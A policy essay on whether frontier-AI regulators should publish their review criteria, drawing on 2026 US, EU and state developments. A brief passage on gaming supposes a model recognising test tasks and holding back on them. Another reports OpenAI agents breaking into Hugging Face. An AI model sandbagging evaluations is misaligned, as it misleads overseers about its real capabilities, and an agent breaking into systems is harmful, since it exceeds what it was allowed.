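# Should AI Regulators Publish the Criteria by Which They Decide?

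## What would it mean for an AI regulator to publish its decision criteria?

Governments have begun to review frontier models before their developers release them. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Reviewers mostly want to know whether a new model would give real help to someone with bad intentions, for instance in breaking into computer networks. A regulator's decision criteria are the aims, factors, thresholds and tests it uses to rule on a model. It can publish all, some or none of them, and people who support the reviews disagree about how much it should publish.

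Suppose a company has just finished training a frontier model and must pick a launch date. The reviewing office may take up to 30 days and asks for models that are nearly ready to launch, so the company cannot submit a rough version months early and fix whatever the reviewers dislike. The reviewers are known to worry about cyberattacks. In the company's own tests, the model broke into about one in five practice networks, and nobody outside the office can tell whether that is too many. The company can announce a date and risk having to withdraw it publicly, or it can wait and pay for idle computers while a competitor launches first.

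In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its model GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI began with a preview for a few trusted partners and wrote that it did not want this to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). Officials have since drawn up a framework for such reviews, but they had not published it by mid-October 2026 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

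### Knowing the function and knowing the facts

It helps to write the review as a function:

ruling = f(facts)

The facts are everything about the case that bears on the outcome, such as what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. The decision function, f, maps those facts to a ruling, which can be more than a yes or no. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a regulator unconvinced by the test results could order more tests, stronger safeguards or more training before allowing the model's release.

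The notation comes from economics. Swanson (2006), in *Have Increases in Federal Reserve Transparency Improved Private Sector Interest Rate Forecasts?*, used it for the US central bank, with the state of the economy as the facts and the interest rate as the ruling. A footnote in the paper makes a distinction that also applies to AI regulation. Transparency is how much the institution tells outsiders about f. Predictability, which Swanson calls "forecastability", is how accurately outsiders forecast the rulings, and for that they need to know the facts as well as f. A central bank could publish its exact rule and still surprise everyone if nobody foresaw a recession.

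The same can happen in a model review. A regulator might publish a pool of several thousand hacking tasks and this rule: after a developer submits a model, officials draw 50 tasks from the pool at random and approve the release if the model completes ten or fewer. Outsiders then know f completely. If the developer has also run its model on the entire pool, and so knows exactly what share of the tasks it can complete, it can calculate the chance of approval using the binomial distribution.

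| Share of the pool that the model can complete | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 15% | 88% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 25% | 26% |
| 30% | 8% |

The company choosing a launch date, whose model is at 20%, has a 58% chance of passing. That is not much better than a coin toss, and disclosing more about the rule would not improve the forecast. A longer test would help most developers. If officials drew 500 tasks and set the limit at 100, a model at 15% would pass more than 99 times in a hundred and a model at 25% less than once, although the rule would be no more public than before. A company whose model is at exactly 20% would still be unable to predict its result.

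A regulator can also be predictable without being transparent. If it had approved every model so far without giving its reasons, developers would probably forecast the next ruling quite well while knowing almost nothing about f.

Swanson allows the function f to change over time. This matters for AI because a developer settles much of a model's design long before the review, so it needs to know what f will be at that later date. I think a difference from central banking matters even more for the dispute about publication. A developer that knows f can change the facts of its own case, whereas traders who learn a central bank's rule cannot change the inflation figures to suit themselves.

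### What there is to publish

A regulator can disclose f in layers instead of publishing all or none of it. For the invented hacking review, the layers might look like this.

| Layer | What the regulator would publish |
|---|---|
| Aims | Released models should give no meaningful help with cyberattacks |
| Factors | Skill at breaking into networks; strength of the safeguards; who gets access; whether anyone can download the model |
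| Thresholds | Approval at ten or fewer completed tasks out of 50 |
| Test methods | A random draw from the pool, with hacking tools available to the model and its safety filters off |
| Test items | The pool itself: every practice network, its planted flaws and the way in |
| Procedure and timetable | Submission of a nearly launch-ready model; an answer within 30 days; one appeal |
| Reasons for past rulings | A memo on why officials turned down an earlier model and what its developer had to change |

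A regulator can publish one layer of its criteria and still leave the next unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the executive order behind the US reviews has two aims, faster innovation and better security. These aims are public, but nobody can work out from them what happens when they conflict. Factors narrow things down somewhat. Press reports give three that bring a model under the US framework: it is closed-source, it is state of the art, and it poses a national-security risk. But a person familiar with the official briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that the last two terms had no clear definition.

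A developer learns much more from published thresholds. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of the AI thresholds that governments had written by January 2025 were based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in an executive order of President Biden's. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. These numbers determine which developers owe extra duties, but not whether a model is safe enough to release. Regulators may not yet have much to publish about that harder threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists among its open questions how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently. So a company that cannot find out what will pass cannot tell from the outside whether regulators are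 keeping their criteria secret or have not yet decided on them.

A regulator can publish its test methods without publishing the test items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that organisations relying on a test to show compliance disclose how they designed it, where the items came from, who the evaluators were and whether the items had leaked into training data. The live items could stay private. A test whose items developers never see is called a held-out test.

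The last layer, reasons for past rulings, shows how f applies to a real case. If officials published why they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and what would have satisfied them, the next developer could learn things that no list of factors contains, much as lawyers read judgments to learn how far a statute reaches.

### How firmly a criterion binds, and what hangs on it

A rule fixes in advance what people may do, like a speed limit, while a standard leaves the matter to judgment case by case, like an instruction to drive reasonably. "Approve at ten tasks or fewer" is a rule and "approve if the model is acceptably safe" is a standard. A regulator could publish the standard word for word and reveal almost nothing about f, since officials determine most of its content only when they apply it. Rules have a different weakness. As the California report notes, most risks vary continuously, but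 a threshold divides them at one point. A model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations escapes duties that apply to a nearly identical model just above the threshold.

Guidance is an agency's published statement of how it reads the law or expects to decide, without the force of law. The hacking regulator might work under the standard "acceptably safe" and issue guidance that it will normally treat eleven completed tasks as a failure. Developers would then plan for that threshold, and officials could still depart from it in an unusual case. In the United States, whether criteria count as guidance or as binding rules has legal consequences. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats criteria for certifying or restricting models as likely "substantive rules", which an agency must publish and open to public comment before they take effect.

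Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before release, whether or not approval depends on the result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares proposals in the US Congress in December 2026 that cover much of this range. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards.

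The line between evaluation and licensing can blur in practice. The June 2026 order disclaims any mandatory licence (quoted in NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). But the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the resulting framework is voluntary "in name only". A company that expects trouble for turning down a request needs to be able to predict the result of a voluntary evaluation about as much as it would a licensing decision.

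### Gaming and honest compliance

Gaming means changing what a test measures without improving what the test exists to protect. It differs from cheating. *Strategic Classification* (2015), a computer-science paper on how people respond to automated decisions, uses the word only for methods that break no rule but give an unintended advantage.

In the earlier example of the regulator with a public pool of hacking tasks, one company's model completes a fifth of them. The company removes the material that taught the model to write attack code from its training data, then trains it again. The new model completes 8% of the pool and does about as badly on unpublished hacking tasks. Its score fell because it is now less useful to an attacker. The company has complied honestly, and the published pool helped by showing it how well its model could hack.

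Another company games the test by training its model to decline the particular tasks in the pool. Its score drops to zero, but an attacker who describes a different network gets the same help as before. A model might also game the test without instruction from its developer, if it could recognise the test tasks and held back on them.

A harder case is a company that adds a filter to block every request resembling the tasks the regulator has described. The filter stops most amateurs, but a skilled attacker rewords the request and gets through. Whether the company has made its model safer depends on which attackers the regulator set out to stop and how often they reword requests, and the score measures neither. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives an everyday example. Rewarding punctuality might make employees more productive, or it might only bring them to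 their desks earlier. The paper defines a change as improvement if it causes the outcome the decision-maker cares about, and as gaming if it affects only the measurement. It proves that anyone who succeeds in rewarding improvement has solved a nontrivial problem of cause and effect. An AI regulator would therefore need to find out what makes a model safe, beyond what scores safe models usually get.

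### The case for publication and the case against it

Supporters of publication argue first that it helps developers meet their launch dates. A developer that knows the criteria can aim for them from the first day of training and drop a doomed design before spending much on it. Supporters also argue that publication restrains officials, because a competitor or a judge can object when similar models get different rulings. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* holds that US licensing criteria may be neither arbitrary nor capricious and that the agency has to apply them consistently. That is hard for outsiders to check if only the agency has read the criteria. The public has a stake too, since the criteria are supposed to protect it. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, as saying, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

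The case against publication rests on Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Tests measure safety only indirectly, through something that correlates with it as long as nobody is trying to raise the score, and publishing the criteria invites everybody to try. *Strategic Classification* describes an extreme case in which a classifier open to public scrutiny loses all its accuracy. For this reason, Google keeps its search-ranking algorithm secret and continues to change it, as *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) notes. The stakes are higher with frontier models than with search results. Published criteria would help a reckless developer as well as a careful one, and a model whose training data included them might learn to pass the tests without being safe.

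The two sides disagree most about publishing test items and hardly at all about publishing aims, because a developer can only meet an aim like "no meaningful help with cyberattacks" by achieving it. For criteria between these extremes, much depends on how good the decision rule is. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) describes conditions under which decision-makers gain from being open, because with the right rule, the people who respond to it improve what it is meant to improve. A regulator with such a rule for frontier models could publish a great deal, but if its rule tracked only the outward signs of a safe model, publishing it would show developers how to produce those signs without making their models safer.

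## What could developers foresee about US federal reviews of frontier models in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, an American developer could let the government test a frontier model and still choose its own launch date. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests. On May 5 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI would evaluate models both before and after release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with weak safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what the models could do without those restrictions. Some of the work could take place in classified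 settings.

The agreements supported information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". The release does not mention a score that would stop a launch, so a developer had no ruling to predict. Less than six weeks later, another bureau of the same department forced two models off the market.

### What the June order set up

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to the Center for American Progress, this began the process that led to Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a secret test and a voluntary review.

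Under subsection (a), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. The phrase could mean choosing the threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it. The director probably does both. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

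This threshold measures hacking ability directly, but like the EU's thresholds for training computation, it decides only which models the process covers. Section 3 describes no result that would justify keeping a model off the market, because on paper it gives nobody the power to do that.

Subsection (b) of the order sets out the framework for voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

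The order's 30-day review period ends on the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe it as a month of review before public release. The order doesn't say how long those partners may have the model before the public does. From the order alone, a company planning a launch could work out when partners would get access, but would have to guess the date of the public launch.

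Subsection (c) disclaims mandatory licensing and any "preclearance, or permitting requirement". In a post quoted by PBS, the White House said more bluntly, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But subsection (c) limits only section 3 and does not affect the government's powers under other laws. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order is vague about how the NSA chooses models.

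### Two restrictions in June

Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that later sued for the framework, puts the deadline for compliance at ninety minutes. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that Commerce had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

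The only detailed account of the reasons therefore comes from the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specifics, but officials had orally described a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

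Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, and nobody outside the government can check its version against the official one. But its account of the weeks before the launch is harder to dismiss. During that time, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. At launch, Anthropic said publicly that narrow jailbreaks would exist and that it did not think anyone could achieve perfect resistance. A careful developer would probably have concluded from this that officials tolerated narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that the standard behind the directive would halt nearly all new frontier releases if officials applied it to everyone.

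A close reading of the June 2 order could not have helped developers foresee the directive either. The directive came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, and according to Protect Democracy the bureau had never used that authority to control access to a model. The bureau later allowed an undisclosed group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. Willison (2026) reproduced the announcement on a software blog.

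While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch but instead began a limited preview on June 26. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the national security concerns came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office, and the administration would approve the first customers case by case. Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could get the model. Nobody published the criteria for customer eligibility.

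OpenAI's own published criteria would have been a poor guide to the federal reviews. The company reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its strongest new model stayed below the "Cyber Critical" level of its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI warned that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

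On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light" for a broad launch. The preview had lasted 12 days, and Anthropic's suspension had lasted 18. From these two cases, a developer in July could reasonably have guessed that a model with strong hacking skills would be delayed by two or three weeks. But two cases are a weak basis for a launch plan, and the developer would have known almost nothing about the criteria. The public record also did not show what Anthropic or OpenAI had changed, if anything, to get the restrictions lifted.

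### The framework that officials finished and did not publish

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that on August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework had met its deadline, but would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. ONCD had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. On August 4, officials presented the final text at the White House to a wider group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

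Officials did not let even this group scan or photograph the document, so the companies have since relied largely on memory, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). More than a month after the briefing, the same sources still did not know how a company should approach the government, who would review its model or what exactly a covered frontier model was. One said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

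Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people at these meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that during the 30 days, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and that several parts of the administration would share the review. Employees' access to the model would also be limited. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might be unable to use their model freely while Washington examined it. That would hinder developers, who use unreleased models internally, but it would also bear on the risks of those models, which earlier proposals had mostly ignored. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The framework contained no process for companies to report such incidents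 publicly.

The reported text excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and adds that nothing in it restricts an open model after release. However, officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering an extension to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. For the moment, developers of open-weight models had a clearer idea of what to expect than developers of closed ones.

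Some people whom Nolan quotes expect the exemption to help developers that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could choose to submit a model. The exemption also leaves strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen out of the reviews. According to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the arrangement works because companies want to be in the US government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that."

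In late September the heads of the leading companies returned to the White House and signed what Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The administration also renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in official use, and CAISI became CAISSI. According to NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. A developer could therefore deal with both an unclassified testing office at Commerce and a classified benchmark under the NSA, and the published documents do not explain how a result from one would affect the other.

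### Who knew what

The layers of disclosure from the earlier example of a hacking review help show how unevenly officials had shared the information by the autumn. The last column lists things that no source reports anyone outside government knowing, though officials may have told an individual company more in private.

| Layer | The public | Companies at the August briefing | Apparently only the government |
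|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Faster innovation and better security, from the order | The same | How officials weigh one aim against the other |
| Factors | Closed-source, state-of-the-art, a national-security risk, from leaks | The framework's wording, from memory | What the last two terms mean, if officials have settled it |
| Thresholds | That a threshold exists, and that the NSA director is in charge of it | Little more, by their own account | The threshold for coverage, and any result that would lead officials to ask for a delay |
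| Test methods | That the benchmark measures hacking skills | No more, as far as anyone has reported | The benchmarking process |
| Test items | Nothing | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | The items |
| Procedure and timetable | Up to 30 days; nearly launch-ready models; logs and secure storage | The framework's terms, but not whom to contact or who reviews | How long the trusted-partner stage lasts, if officials have set a limit |
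| Reasons for past rulings | The companies' accounts of their own cases | The same, plus whatever officials told each company about its own model | The official reasons for the June restrictions and for lifting them |

The row on thresholds doesn't show that sources disagree about what the order keeps secret. Axios reported in August that both the threshold for coverage and the benchmark were classified. Protect Democracy reads the order as classifying only the benchmarking method. Both readings are possible because the word "classified" in the order describes the process, and the order does not describe the threshold separately.

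The public may also be getting less information than before. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, on the investment website Value The Markets, reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The website is not a strong source. CAISI's own page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, so any halt did not cover everything.

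### The lawsuit and the case for secrecy

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It made the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records. None of the offices had produced a record by September 1, when the group sued in the federal court in Washington. Its brief argued that the government was applying undisclosed rules to every release that went through the framework, and that nobody could examine those rules in time. It also pointed to people who had decisions to make that autumn, such as California's legislators, who were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

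In mid-September the parties filed a joint report that narrowed the request. The refusal came on October 30, despite an agreement in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. ONCD had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the government's index of them:

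- One record is the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. It is seven pages long.
- Another is a draft executive order from May 24, also seven pages, which the government cites as the record on legal authority.
- The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The dates of these messages suggest that officials were clearing partners the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, five weeks before the framework was final. The framework's seven pages also had to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property, which cannot have left much room for detailed criteria. The document may be so short because officials put the criteria elsewhere or had not worked them out.

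The government is withholding the framework mainly for national security reasons. It warned in its letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage". It has not publicly explained the danger, but the reasoning is not hard to reconstruct. A benchmark of hacking skills, written with the NSA's help, would show which attacks the agency knows how to measure and which ones worry it. Foreign intelligence services could learn from a published threshold roughly how much hacking ability the United States considers dangerous. If they also knew which models had crossed it, they would know which were most worth stealing. A developer could also avoid review by training a model to score just below the threshold.

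The government gives a separate reason for not naming the trusted partners. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted for national-security purposes. Publishing the names would expose the companies' business and could show attackers which hospitals, banks or utilities had early help finding their weak points and which did not. The government withheld the draft order to protect internal deliberation and legal advice.

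These are serious reasons for hiding the benchmark, the test items and probably the threshold. They apply much less to whom a developer should contact, which offices take part in a review or how long the trusted-partner stage can last, because a foreign government would learn very little from those details.

The government's position also shifted between August and October. When Axios asked in August why the framework would stay private, the White House official said that officials did not have to "broadcast" a document just because it was "unclassified." In October, ONCD withheld the same framework partly under Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. Officials may have classified the text in between, or the first official may have been imprecise. Whether the framework was classified could matter in court, since US law limits how far agencies can rely on rules they keep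 secret. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it by November 6.

### Smaller developers, and licensing in all but name

On September 9, 28 organisations wrote to the president to ask for the framework's release. Semafor, which first reported the letter, described a coalition from both left and right, and the signatories do range from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts of the framework. They ask for its "standrds, requirements, structure, and operational details", which go beyond procedure and probably include material that the NSA would want to protect.

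The letter's economic argument is that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the biggest firms' models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument. The signatories give no example of a developer that has lost customers or investment this way, and sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework anyway. The disadvantage is likely to appear later, when a smaller company approaches the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a chance to edit the draft, whereas the newcomer would have to find out for itself whether the framework covered its model, possibly after spending its training budget.

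The Center for American Progress argues from the sequence of events that all this amounts to licensing for the large companies too. Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market on June 12. Two weeks later OpenAI gave up the launch it wanted, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news", and waited until the administration cleared a wider release. The Center's view is that no single step created a licensing system, but OpenAI was hardly free to refuse when it had just watched Anthropic lose its best models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar conclusion. Nolan quotes him calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicting something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

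OpenAI's explanation lends this some support. The company wrote that it accepted the preview because it considered that the strongest path to broad availability within weeks, which implies that refusing might have meant a longer wait. But no developer is known to have refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

The Anthropic case is weak evidence that refusing a review brings punishment. The Center for American Progress writes of an administration "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", but by Anthropic's account the company had worked with the government on testing for weeks before the launch. Anthropic and the government were also in a separate dispute over military contracts, which may or may not have played a part. The case is much better evidence that taking part in testing does not protect a release. That may be worse news for a developer trying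 to plan, because if refusal reliably led to punishment, a company could at least avoid it by agreeing.

Some critics do not object to the power itself. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A formal licence would normally come with an application procedure, stated grounds for refusal and a way to appeal. The June order expressly creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not use it to compel an answer.

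## What do European, state and British authorities tell developers in advance?

The European Union publishes much more than the US federal government does about how it oversees frontier models. Before training a model, a company can read the AI Act, the European Commission's guidelines on the Act and a Code of Practice for developers. These documents are fairly precise about which models fall under the strictest rules and what their developers must submit, but much vaguer about how safe a model has to be.

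The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are among the world's most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of European and American rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that about 18 models had exceeded that threshold by May 2026.

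A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 52 it can argue at the same time that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. If the Commission rejects the argument, the strictest rules apply.

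The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark scores and how many businesses in the EU use it. The list doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries, so the developer of a small but very capable model cannot tell from it whether the Commission will designate the model.

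### Developers write the tiers

The EU AI Act gives developers of models with systemic risk four main duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. As CSIS notes, the Act defines these duties broadly and leaves the details to the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and most leading American developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

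The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines its own tiers, mostly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The developer also decides which safeguards each tier requires and when the remaining risk is acceptable, and it commits to release a model only if the risks meet that standard.

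Suppose two companies use the invented hacking test from earlier. Company A requires its strongest safeguards once a model can break into a fifth of the practice networks, and Company B sets the threshold at half. A model that breaks into 30% of them would need the safeguards at A but not at B. Both thresholds are measurable, and the Code's wording doesn't clearly rule out either. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to judge whether each company had justified its choice.

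In the notation ruling = f(facts), the developer's own thresholds have become part of the facts, and f is the AI Office's view of what makes a set of thresholds good enough. A developer can be fairly sure that skipping a required step or ignoring its own tiers will get it into trouble. It is much harder to predict whether the Office will find the tiers too lax, because the Code gives a standard for judging them rather than a rule. Rivals' frameworks are an imperfect guide, because signatories send the full document to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

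The Code's provision on outside evaluators leaves similar room for judgment. According to CSIS, signatories must use them unless the model resembles one already considered safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". A developer can use the similarity exception to avoid an outside evaluation before launch, but must guess how similar the AI Office will want the two models to be.

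Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can launch without the Commission's approval, but it needs to know whether it could lose the European market afterwards. Decisions that explain the Commission's reasons would help most, but its powers are four months old, so it cannot yet have issued many. The procedure at least gives companies some protection. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. By contrast, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the American directive in June.

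### Three states with nearly the same law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found their scope and substance very similar, except that Illinois adds audits. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*).

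SB 53 sets some criteria and leaves others to companies (AGORA, 2025). The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

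This specifies how bad the harm must be, but not how likely. A company that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident cannot tell from the law whether that is acceptable. The law instead requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set their own thresholds, apply safeguards and decide on release. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model. SB 53 does not require state approval for a release, so the company decides when to launch.

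A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A court can check whether a company kept a promise to hold back any model that breaks into a fifth of its practice networks. A company that promises only to "carefully weigh" hacking ability runs a much lower risk of a penalty. Companies can also change their frameworks without permission, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

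SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on government bodies to check what the companies claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out such laws, defends this approach on the ground that companies hold much of the technical expertise. But the report treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. A California developer in late 2026 therefore knew that it needed a framework, but not how specific the state would want it to be.

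SB 53 lets the developer redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The White House cited some of the same interests when it withheld every page of its own framework. Under SB 53, the public can still read the rest of the document and see where material was removed.

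An early, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. According to CSIS, the final version adopted California's thresholds for computation and revenue. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

Illinois kept independent audits in its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, described the yearly audits as the first such requirement in the country. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Audits might make companies' frameworks less vague, since an auditor needs something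 definite to check, but an auditor who holds a company to its own thresholds will not necessarily ask whether they are strict enough.

California may soon stop leaving the criteria to companies. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). On November 18, the governor's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state writes its own safety standards, developers will have to predict how it will apply them.

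### How a published number goes out of date

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is about as clear as published criteria get. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

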